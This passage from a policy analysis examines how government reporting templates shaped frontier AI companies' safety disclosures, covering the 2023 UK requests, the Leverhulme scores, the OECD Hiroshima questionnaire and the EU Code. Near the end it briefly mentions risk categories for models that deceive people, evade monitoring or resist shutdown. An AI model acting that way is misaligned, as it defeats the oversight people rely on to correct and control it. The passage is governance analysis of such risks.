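Meta and OpenAI probably already had text about privacy and creators' rights because other people had been pressing them on those subjects. When a heading is new to a company, the company seems to fill that section with the most closely related material it already has. If so, a reader who sees only that all the companies wrote something about training data will overestimate how much they had in common.

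The companies said that much of the work predated the requests. Google DeepMind said that many of the government's questions concerned processes it already had in place, and that others concerned practices it was still building. Meta said the White House commitments reflected things it had been building into its products for years. Companies have an interest in saying so, but the reused material suggests they were at least partly right.

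The request got companies to disclose more. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary on the event, called this an excellent development because outsiders could now compare companies and push them to do better. Google DeepMind, which had no published scaling policy, sketched one under the request's heading on scaling. It was considering placing each model in a risk category before training, checking during training that the model was not far exceeding its predicted performance, and having an expert committee decide afterwards whether to relax the safeguards. The public might not have seen this sketch so early without the request.

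### The Leverhulme review

Within days, a group convened around the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge had scored the companies' answers. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, describes how 15 reviewers compared six companies' policies with the 42 practices. A company earned two points for each practice its policies met, one for each they might meet and none for each they failed to meet, so the maximum was 84. At least two people assigned and checked each score.

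| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points | Reviewers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Data controls | Seems to have taken the heading to mean user data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling | Had not yet published a policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | Capability scaling | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Capability scaling | Had not yet published its policy |
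| Amazon | 58% | Model reporting and information sharing | No commitment to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | Security and misuse | Touches on its support for open release |

One point equals about 1.2 percentage points, so OpenAI is a single point behind the two companies just above it. Reviewers writing "maybe" instead of "meets" for one practice would account for that gap. The gap between Anthropic and Meta is far too large to explain that way.

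None of the six companies met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess their training data or the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. They also did poorly on sharing information with governments. All six met "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which a large AI company seems unlikely to fail. The reviewers suspected that the government had worded it too loosely.

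Anthropic's low marks on data controls show how much a score can depend on reading the question correctly. The reviewers found no account of how the company collected training data responsibly, audited its datasets or reduced the risks from them. Anthropic may have done little of this, or it may have done a good deal but described something else. It wrote its answer before the government published the detailed practices that would have cleared up the misunderstanding.

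### Marking the answers and marking the list

The reviewers scored companies only on the 42 practices the government had requested, so the scores don't measure whether those were the right practices to request. A company that followed all 42 would get full marks even if the list omitted the worst danger, and would get no credit for spending half its safety budget on that danger. Readers can enter their own scores in the reviewers' public spreadsheet, but only for the same 42 practices.

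The list also determines how much each area counts, because every practice carries two points and an area counts for more if officials happened to divide it into more practices. Meta's marks also reflect a policy judgement. The government accepted in its paper that open release allows more public scrutiny of low-risk models, but it also held that developers who release models openly have fewer ways to prevent misuse. Anyone who thinks the benefit of scrutiny outweighs the risk of misuse will read Meta's low score partly as a disagreement with the government.

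Nate Soares, with contributions from Matthew Gray, critiqued the requests themselves in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people, and Soares wants an indefinite pause on progress towards such AI. He thought most of the nine requests were fine but that some things were "glaringly missing", above all independent risk assessment.

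He meant that a panel of independent actuaries should estimate how much danger each company was creating, so that nobody had to take the company's word for it. Governments could then use the estimates to decide whether the company should be allowed to continue. This went further than hiring outsiders to attack a model, which the government had suggested in its paper. The outside testing in the EU Code and the yearly audits in Illinois go part of the way, but neither produces an independent estimate of a company's total risk.

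Soares also thought that the research heading, by asking companies to "identify and address" emerging risks, assumed they could do so while continuing to build AI the same way. If that whole approach turned out to be unsafe, a company could report faithfully under the heading for years without having to consider abandoning the approach. A template can therefore leave out a possible conclusion as well as a risk, which is a problem even for readers who don't share his pessimism.

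Gray, who had read the answers more closely, doubted that they contained enough to judge, except where a company argued with the question or said something plainly foolish. He asked whether it matters that one company pays up to $15,000 for a reported flaw and another up to $20,000, and what a reader should conclude about a company that gives no figure. He thought a serious assessment would have to look at companies' track records. He noticed that Microsoft never mentioned biological or nuclear risks. He also objected that Google DeepMind, when asked about monitoring misuse, described how it tallied the benefits to researchers of AlphaFold, its protein-structure system.

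Soares, Gray and the Leverhulme reviewers ranked the companies in much the same way. All three put Anthropic first or tied for first with OpenAI, Amazon fifth and Meta last. The answers therefore probably partly reflect how seriously each company took safety, although Soares and Gray also drew on outside knowledge. The agreement doesn't show that the list was a good one, because a company that cares about safety is likely to do better than its rivals on both listed and unlisted work. The three also disagreed about how good the answers were. The Leverhulme reviewers gave Anthropic a B, while Soares would have given every company an F.

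### The White House commitments, scored later

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check using a different list, the eight American commitments. The study turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about three-quarters of them and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. A company got a point only if it had itself published sufficient evidence by the end of 2024.

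The average score on the American list was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Meta scored 67 percent, compared with 48 on the British list. Part of that difference may be because the researchers had an extra year of documents and used everything a company had published instead of one set of answers. But the lists also cover different topics. Google DeepMind's "AI for Good" material fitted none of the nine British areas, while three of the 30 American indicators concern public benefit and education.

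Several subjects did badly although the White House had named them:

- Protection of model weights averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, which does not fit its scores for individual companies.)
- Rewards for outsiders who report flaws averaged 34 percent, and eight companies scored zero.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing for all the risks that the commitments specified.
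- Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government.
- Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

Every company, by contrast, had published something about what its models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since customers want to know what they are buying. Marks for labelling AI-generated content were also high, averaging 92 percent, but many companies scored well simply because they made no audio or image models. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent.

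The number of zeros suggests that naming a subject is not enough to draw effort to it. The White House set up no way to check on the companies, which in the multitask model leaves them little reason to shift effort. But a zero does not necessarily mean that a company did nothing. Except in the commitment on public reporting, companies had promised to act but not to publish proof that they had, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft. Some signatories also do little model development of their own, so the commitment on model weights hardly applies to them.

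A company can tell one government that it has a safeguard and later get no credit for it when scored against another government's list. In 2023 Meta told the British government that insider threat detection programmes supported its computing environments, and Google DeepMind mentioned a dedicated team for insider threats. Wang and colleagues credited only Anthropic with an insider threat programme. They may not have come across the other two statements, or they may have wanted more than a sentence.

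Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the scores can't show how much any of them changed. The researchers recommend that future commitments require companies to report publicly on what they did, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed their behavior.

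### What became of the nine areas

Later documents give some idea of which British headings lasted. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) is especially useful because it reports progress on the promises made at both Bletchley and Seoul. The table draws on it and on what other companies have published since. Its last column covers only the safety chapter of the EU Code.

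| British heading, 2023 | What followed | In the EU Code and SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scaling | Published frontier safety frameworks | Yes |
| Evaluations and red teaming | Published test results, and agreements with outside testers | Yes |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Regular reports on new models; sharing with governments still partly voluntary | Yes |
| Security controls | Included in safety frameworks | Yes |
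| Vulnerability reporting | Payments for reported flaws | Mainly as incident response |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | A shared technical standard | No |
| Research on risks | Projects and grants, with no standard document | No |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Public reports on misuse that companies disrupted | As part of mitigation |
| Data controls and audits | Little under this heading | No |

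The companies' responses on capability scaling are the easiest to trace. Only Anthropic had published a capability scaling policy when the Leverhulme group marked the answers. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. Google DeepMind updated its own framework in February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported. In 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to cover both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the company's older policy. The existence of these documents is weak evidence of their quality, and the median score in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is 18 percent.

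It is hard to say how much of this the British request caused. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, the month of the letter, and OpenAI was already drafting one. The government's phrase "responsible capability scaling" also closely resembles the title of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so the idea was probably in circulation before officials used it as a heading. When OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, it described them as aligned with steps it had already taken. The summits seem to have influenced when companies published, since several of these documents came out just before one. They may also have sped up companies that had been slower to start. The later laws gave all the companies a further reason to keep such documents up to date, so the letter's effect is impossible to isolate.

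Companies still share information with governments, but the arrangements are less settled. OpenAI signed an agreement with the American AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and both the American and the British institute tested its o1 models. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) expanded its work with the British institute to include shared access to models, data and ideas. But in September 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving the British institute the chance to test it first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic and the institute had worked together closely before that, and neither has said the relationship is over.

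The research heading prompted the most concrete promise of effort in the 2023 answers discussed here. OpenAI told the British government that it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to a team called Superalignment, which was to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's progress report of February 2025 mentions neither the team nor the 20 percent. It refers more generally to safety and alignment research teams and does not show how much computing power the work had received.

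Labelling shows that companies can make progress on a subject that is not in the EU Code's safety chapter or SB 53. In May 2024 OpenAI joined the steering committee of C2PA, an industry coalition that maintains a standard for recording where digital content came from. By early 2025 it was embedding that record in all images from DALL·E 3 and all videos from Sora. The work did not depend on one government's list, because an industry body supported the labels and other companies' products had to be able to read them.

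Data controls had no such support. OpenAI's progress report has no section on training data, and its closest reference is the phrase "data redaction" in a list of safeguards. Later templates dropped the heading on data controls, but this may have displaced little work, because Meta and OpenAI had never answered that heading as the government meant it.

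## What companies say the Hiroshima questionnaire changed

The answers companies gave the British government in 2023 don't show whether writing them changed anything at work. Researchers have asked some of the people who filled in the Hiroshima questionnaire, which the OECD runs for the G7, whether it changed anything. Those respondents mostly describe better coordination between departments. The published findings contain no case of a company that moved staff, money or tests from one risk to another because of the questionnaire.

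### What the questions invite

Fourteen of the 39 questions in OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first version, begin with "Does your organization". A company can answer most of these truthfully with a yes and a sentence of reassurance. One long question asks which kinds of information a company makes public, and its list runs from the results of safety evaluations to assessments of discrimination and risks to human rights. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) covers the whole list in one sentence: "All of the information listed is included in publicly available documentation." (HAIP is short for Hiroshima AI Process.)

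The last part of the form includes a question about whether the organisation prioritises AI projects that support the UN Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets on poverty, health, climate and other issues. The question ends "Please provide examples." According to OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first round, organisations linked projects in healthcare, education, accessibility and climate action to the UN goals. The summary puts this under the heading "Reporting brought attention to collective interests", which seems generous, since the form had asked companies to make this link.

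A company may need to do little to answer the question about the UN goals. Anthropic pointed to a web page on its public benefit work, which it said highlights Constitutional AI, its method of training a model to follow written principles. That method has no particular connection with the goals. Companies had responded to the British heading on training data in much the same way.

Vaguer questions sometimes drew broader answers. The OECD's form asks how companies work with others on "systemic risks" but doesn't define the term, so OpenAI could decide what to include. Its answer in the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) covers child sexual abuse material, election integrity, biological and chemical threats, and the effects of language models on jobs. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would exclude most of these topics.

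### Who studied the answers

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025), an OECD analysis based on the first 20 reports, describes what organisations said they did. The OECD publishes reports without checking them, so the analysis could not establish whether the descriptions were accurate. The OECD (2025) nevertheless said, when announcing the analysis, that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure.

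Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 participants for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*. Seven were Japanese companies and four were American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). Most interviewees had drafted their company's answers. They spoke for 30 to 45 minutes on condition of anonymity, though some companies shared a session because of scheduling problems. Most of the interviewees also attended a meeting at the University of Tokyo in June 2025.

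The widest study came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the questionnaire or worked for major developers and deployers. They deliberately included people who knew little about the questionnaire and organisations that knew it but had not completed it. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group. The survey is therefore better evidence of how AI specialists see the questionnaire than of what happened inside the companies that completed it.

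### Links, blanks and missing numbers

The reports that Bogen and colleagues read ranged from 9 to 60 pages. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, and about a third answered some questions by referring back to earlier answers. Anthropic's 10-page report consists mostly of references to sections of its Transparency Hub, a website where it describes its safety practices. OpenAI's report is 30 pages long and repeats some text under different questions.

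Links save a company from writing everything twice, and the linked page may hold more information than any answer would. But a company can rewrite a web page at any time. Someone who wants to know in 2028 what Anthropic was doing in April 2025 may follow a link in the report and find a description of its 2028 practices. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that although companies under intense public scrutiny had the most capacity to give details, some gave fewer and steered readers towards documents they had written for their own purposes.

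Several organisations marked multiple questions "not applicable". TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company, did so for several sections because it does not deploy advanced AI systems, though its 43-page report was still the second longest of the 24, according to the study's appendix. Other companies also had reasonable grounds, since a business that builds software on someone else's model can't say much about how the model's developer chose the training data. Still, a question that a company can decline to answer without explanation is unlikely to make it start work on a subject it has ignored.

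Bogen and colleagues found that companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and often did not distinguish measures already in place from planned ones. OpenAI, for example, reported that more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages, had tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before its release. Its answer omits their success rate and refers readers to a separate document for details. The researchers partly blamed the form, whose questions covered whether companies did something but not exactly what they did.

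### Clearer roles, but no sign of moved effort

All three studies report the view that filling in the form helped companies internally. Participants told the OECD that the process had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Many of the Tokyo interviewees valued the coordination between departments that the work required. Bogen and colleagues add that filling in the form can help a company spot gaps and consolidate existing policies.

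The questionnaire could plausibly have spillover effects. When a form asks who handles incidents, how staff are trained and when policies change, someone at the company has to find out. If that person discovers that two departments each thought the other was responsible for incident reports, and the company fixes this, work on every kind of risk may become easier.

Some interviewees told Ema and colleagues that they had mainly rearranged public information, while others had to gather new data. Several Japanese companies had considerable difficulty explaining the exercise to the departments concerned and coordinating their answers. OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the work takes three to four hours, depending on how easily a company can find the information. Even if it takes ten times as long, the writing could displace little safety research at a company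 the size of Microsoft, though it might matter at a firm with nine employees.

Neither Ema and colleagues nor Bogen and colleagues describe a particular hire, test or safeguard that a company added after completing the form. The OECD's summary has a finding headed "Research and investment in AI safety are growing", but it gives no spending figures, and one round of reports cannot show growth.

In the Brookings survey, Bogen and colleagues asked respondents who had submitted a report whether completing it "help[ed] incentivize internal changes to your organization's policies", with yes, maybe and no as the options. Their published findings do not give the number of people who chose each. The question was about policies, so even a unanimous yes would not have shown a change in safety effort. Nobody asked whether work on some other risk had stopped, so the studies could not have detected any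 displacement.

The people who answered also had reasons to be positive. Every company had volunteered, and most of the Tokyo interviewees had carried out the exercise they were judging. The meeting in Tokyo included officials from the Japanese ministry that had championed the Hiroshima process. The OECD was assessing its own questionnaire. Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which had submitted reports, and one of the study's co-authors had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. Brookings disclosed all this, and the study is critical in many places. But participants, organisers and funders would all have liked to hear that the process was good for companies internally, and nobody checked that finding against company records.

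### Why participants opposed rankings

At the Tokyo meeting, Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking and a set of criteria for evaluating the reports. Some participants objected strongly. According to University of Tokyo (2025) slides on the project, many companies opposed scores that ignored differences between business models. For instance, a telecoms operator that uses other companies' models would look negligent compared with OpenAI on any question about protecting model weights.

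The OECD's summary adds that ranking could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. Ema and colleagues largely came to agree, and warned auditors, rating agencies and journalists about Goodhart's law. The experience of the American law schools partly supports them.

Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies also have a more self-interested reason to object, since a comparison might make them look bad. But they point out that when readers cannot tell a strong report from a weak one, a company with unusually good practices gains little from describing them.

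In the multitask model's terms, participants are rewarded almost entirely for filing a report rather than for the work it describes. They can now receive recognition under an official Hiroshima brand, but OECD's *Browse Reports* states that this recognition does not endorse their practices or AI systems. Without rankings or checks, the questionnaire probably does little to shift companies' effort toward or away from the work it asks about.

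### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. OECD (2026) presents it as simpler, more structured and easier for small businesses. It has 31 numbered questions, most of which offer tick boxes before any space to write. Many have several parts.

Respondents first state whether they develop models, build applications on them or deploy AI systems. Each question is then marked with the roles it applies to, so a company that only deploys AI is no longer expected to explain where the training data came from. This addresses one of the most common complaints in all three studies.

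The subjects have changed too, as a comparison with OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* shows:

| Subject | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | Open question on how the company defines and classifies them | Boxes for methods of classification, then an open question on thresholds for severe risks |
| Incident reports | Yes or no to using them | Open question on how the company uses them after deployment |
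| Bias in data | Open question on "harmful bias" | Open question on "data quality and fairness" |
| Systemic risks | Open question on working with others to address them | Grid of partners for risks with "cascading socio-economic impacts", then examples |
| Social and economic effects | Separate questions on reducing risks and increasing benefits | One question on "considerations" |
| UN goals | Two questions asking for examples | Gone, replaced by a question on public benefit |
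| AI agents | Nothing specific | Questions and boxes on permissions, monitoring and interruption |
| Testing in many languages | Nothing | A box under risk evaluation |

Agents are AI systems that plan and act with some independence, for example by making purchases or changing files. Companies filling in the form report whether they limit what their agents can do, log the agents' actions and can interrupt them. They also report how they assess the risks when several agents interact. The box on languages and a question on publishing statistics about how people use AI came from the New Delhi commitments of February 2026. Both were priorities of the summit's host, and a different body added them to its form within about three months.

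A field labelled "Tools used / Metrics used" now follows most questions. This partly addresses the complaint about missing numbers, but a company can name a benchmark without giving its score. The questionnaire also includes an optional request to estimate the staff time and annual expense of "compliance activities". This is the closest it comes to asking about safety effort, but the estimate could reflect paperwork as much as testing. The questionnaire doesn't ask for a breakdown by risk.

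### Whether boxes narrow the answers

The question on types of risk gives the clearest reason to think that reporting templates shape what companies treat as safety. In 2025 OpenAI answered the open version with eight groups of risks, including privacy, fairness and the ways other businesses might misuse its models. A company can now tick a box to confirm it has a taxonomy of risks without revealing what is in it. The open question that follows is about severe risks, and the examples in the boxes are CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy, so someone filling in this part of the form would naturally write about those. Privacy and copyright have their own questions later on, but companies now have one less place to mention harms that don't, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

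The questionnaire also loses information by asking only one question about social and economic "considerations". The question's examples include AI adoption, productivity and workforce transitions, so a company can tick the box whether it studies which jobs its models might destroy or how to sell more models.

But an open question doesn't guarantee a broad answer, as Anthropic's links show. Version 2.0 also replaced some closed questions with open ones. In the first version, Anthropic and OpenAI could answer the question on incident reports with just "yes", but now they have to explain how such reports lead to corrective action. Checkboxes can be useful reminders, too. The question on finding risks lists 17 practices, from outside red teaming to checks for vulnerable groups, and a small firm that has never considered half of them might try one. A large developer that already does most of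 them can use the same list to look thorough quickly, since a tick for red teaming doesn't show whether the work took an afternoon or six months.

The people who write the questionnaire's options also decide what counts as good practice. Version 2.0's options for safeguarding the lawful use of training data include sensible precautions, such as avoiding websites known for piracy. They also include preparing data through a "transformative" process and training that makes "non-consumptive use" of the material. Those phrases come from AI developers' legal defense of training on copyrighted work under American law. A company that ticks these boxes is stating its legal position, which does little to protect anyone else.

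Microsoft has said it worked in the informal OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0, IT Brief Australia reported, but this doesn't show that Microsoft or any other company proposed those two boxes. Companies had also helped with the first version, so this questionnaire, too, partly reflects which questions the industry was willing to accept. Ema and colleagues list 17 organisations that contributed to the first version, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 went on to submit a report. Meta did not.

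Companies' answers are clearly easier to compare now. Checkboxes let a researcher count how many application developers say they can interrupt their agents, which was impossible when each company answered in its own words. The risk is that people will read the counts and ignore the text. A chart of the listed practices will omit anything described under "other", and companies that notice this may stop describing those practices.

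### The second round

By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report under version 2.0. The OECD set 1 September 2026 as the deadline for reports to be included in its next review. By the end of November, its website listed 35 reports from 2026. Of these, 31 are dated 2 October, so the list can't be used to tell how many arrived on time. Only about 20 of the organisations that had pledged were on the list. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank had pledged but had no 2026 report listed, though the OECD accepts reports at any time. The OECD had not published its review by early December.

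When the review appears, any differences from the first one may reflect who answered more than the form itself. Ten of the 35 reports come from French organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP, whereas the first round had none. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch. Nine of the 25 reports in the first round came from Japan, which started the Hiroshima process.

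A fairer test would compare the answers of companies that completed both versions. At least 15 of the 25 first-round participants filed again in 2026, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. If they all dropped the same subjects when the questions changed, the form would be the most likely cause of the change in their answers.

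## Company policies and government lists compared over time

Companies date each version of their frontier safety frameworks, so anyone can check whether a risk entered company policy before or after it entered a government's list. This comparison is of little use for biological weapons and cyberattacks, because companies and governments have broadly agreed about them since 2023. It is more useful for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from its framework three months before the EU made it a compulsory risk category.

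### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four risks and graded each from low to critical: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi considered tracking persuasion one of the first version's best features, since similar frameworks at other companies didn't.

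The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out on 15 April 2025 and tracked three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It no longer tracked persuasion. OpenAI also created a separate list of "research categories" for capabilities that might cause severe harm but didn't yet qualify for tracking, and that list didn't include persuasion either.

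OpenAI explained that it would now track a capability only if the risk met five criteria:

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a path from the capability to severe harm
- measurable: tests can follow the capability closely
- severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars
- net new: nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of about 2021
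- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can stop it after it begins

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. It didn't go through the criteria one by one. Propaganda that swings an election would probably fail on severity, since it need not kill anyone, and perhaps on speed.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion by relying on its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restricting the use of its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigating influence operations. It also promised to keep studying how its models persuade people and affect their emotional well-being. The main practical consequence, reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), was that OpenAI would stop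 assessing models for this risk before release. This changed the company's safety effort as well as its wording, although some of the work may only have moved to after release.

Experts disagreed about the downgrade. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI found the decision reasonable because manipulation is hard to test for before release and harder to define than help with a chemical weapon. Persuasion itself is quite measurable. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot could get people to question conspiracy theories. It is much harder to say when a persuasive model is dangerous, because the same skill can also be used to convince people of falsehoods.

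No government had told OpenAI to drop the category. The EU Code was still a draft and SB 53 had not passed. OpenAI's own criteria seem to have favoured sudden, enormous and easily measured harms over slow and diffuse ones, which is what critics fear government lists will do. OpenAI also said Meta's framework had partly influenced the criteria, so a competitor's policy may have mattered more in this case than any official template.

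### A dispute over the EU's draft

In a similar argument that spring, some Members of the European Parliament complained that the latest draft of the Code had weakened the testing of models for disinformation and harm to democracy. According to Goldman and Kahn, the draft had changed these tests from a requirement to something companies could consider voluntarily.

In July, the final Code made harmful manipulation one of the four specified systemic risks, with a definition that mentions damage to democratic processes. The drafters may have partly conceded to the legislators after the spring, but the legislators may also have wanted something broader than the final category. "Strategic distortion" of people's beliefs would hardly cover a chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date by mistake.

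Companies also influenced the drafting. According to a statement on the final text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, it went through several rounds of drafting with feedback from AI providers, civil society and independent experts. Companies were therefore commenting on the EU's list while revising their own.

### Google DeepMind adds a threshold

On 22 September 2025, ten weeks after the Code came out, Google DeepMind published a new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts, and so cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google called the threshold exploratory and warned that it might change a great deal.

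If a model crossed the manipulation threshold, Google would still have to develop safeguards and prepare a safety case before release. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Google also recommended the same protection against model theft as for CBRN and cyber risks. It argued against stricter protection on the grounds that manipulation causes harm more slowly and society has ways of defending itself.

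*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google also told Axios it had developed a new suite of manipulation tests, some with human participants. These tests are the best evidence in this case that a company did new work on manipulation at about the time a government listed it.

It is unclear whether the Code caused the work. *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, published by iTnews, reproduces a passage in which three Google DeepMind executives wrote that the threshold built on the company's earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people. That may be true, but the Code may still have determined when a research topic became a threshold. Google used the Code's name for the risk, "harmful manipulation", where OpenAI had said "persuasion". It also promised to review the framework's suitability for managing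 "systemic risk", another of the EU's terms. Google probably had the Code in mind when drafting the framework, but the borrowed terms can't show that it would have skipped the tests without the Code.

The next version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, changed little about manipulation. It slightly raised the recommended level of security for all three kinds of misuse. It also added thresholds at lower levels of harm for CBRN risks and for models that might evade human oversight. It added none for manipulation, which remained exploratory, but it added none for cyberattacks either.

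### What the dates can prove

Dates can rule out some explanations. The Code cannot have led OpenAI to start tracking persuasion in 2023, because its text did not exist yet. Google added its threshold ten weeks after the Code was published, but this doesn't establish that the Code was the cause, since Google might have added it that September anyway. Even a policy that predates the final Code may be a response to it, because companies could read drafts months earlier.

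Comparing companies that signed the Code's safety chapter with companies that didn't would be more convincing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and Meta refused. In December 2025, METR listed the risks that each company's main policy covered. Of these seven companies, only Google included manipulation in its policy, so five of the six signatories omitted it, as Meta did.

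Some of them had not revised their policies since the Code appeared. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gives the dates for five of the seven. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies were older than the Code. Meta's was dated 14 July (four days after the Code), xAI's 20 August and Google's 22 September. Google and xAI were the two signatories that published a version after the Code, and only Google added manipulation.

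Meta's policy covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. It had no category for loss of control, while all six signatories addressed autonomy, automated AI research or loss of control. Signing the Code may not explain this difference, since Anthropic and OpenAI had their categories before the Code was final. Meta already had the shortest list, and the outlook behind that list may also have made it reluctant to sign. Because only one large company refused, there is no good way to separate the effect of the Code from the character of the companies that accepted it.

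### Manipulation in OpenAI's compliance document

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026 to comply with SB 53, is also the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. Manipulation returned, as one of four risks with the same names as the Code's, but OpenAI treated it very differently from the other three:

| | Cyber offence | CBRN | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
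|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tiers | Three | Three | Three, mostly exploratory | None |
| Second tier | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Does an expert's long projects and can reliably evade monitoring | None |
| Estimates of how likely and severe the harm is | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approach at an early stage |
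| Testing before release | Tests against the tiers, with further expert evidence | The same, with priority for biology | Tests against the tiers, with further expert evidence | No specific test; OpenAI doubts this is the best method |
| Safeguards | Depend on the model's capability | Depend on the model's capability | Depend on the model's capability | Monitoring after release is the main example |

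Most of the wording can be traced to government documents or to OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's definitions of cyber and CBRN risks repeat whole phrases from the Code, such as the one about lowering "barriers to entry for malicious actors". Its definition of loss of control combines the Code's language with SB 53's list of crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft). The thresholds for the upper two tiers of cyber and CBRN risks come almost word for word from the Preparedness Framework.

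OpenAI had no manipulation threshold to reuse, having removed the category a year earlier. It may have relied on existing material, as companies did with the British heading on training data. But OpenAI wrote new tiers for loss of control, which describe a model's ability to deceive people or evade monitoring. Its Preparedness Framework had a threshold for AI self-improvement but none for these abilities, so a heading can prompt a company to write something new. SB 53 and the Code both list loss of control, while only the Code lists manipulation, and OpenAI may simply consider loss of control the greater danger.

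OpenAI's passage on manipulation also resembles Google's. Both companies described the field as new and their approach as exploratory, and both used the phrase "may be substantially changed over time". OpenAI applied the phrase to "this risk tier", although its document has no tier for manipulation. OpenAI seems to have adapted Google's caveat without adopting the threshold it applied to. This would be an example of the copying DiMaggio and Powell described.

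Signatories to the Code are expected to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's public document appears to fall short of this, but it is only a summary, and the full version that goes to the AI Office may contain more.

A missing threshold matters because companies use thresholds to decide how to act on test results. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from several days of test results and expert assessments. If a model has critical capabilities, the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. No test result about manipulation,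 however alarming, could trigger this requirement, because OpenAI has not defined what would count as a critical manipulation capability.

### A policy without a company

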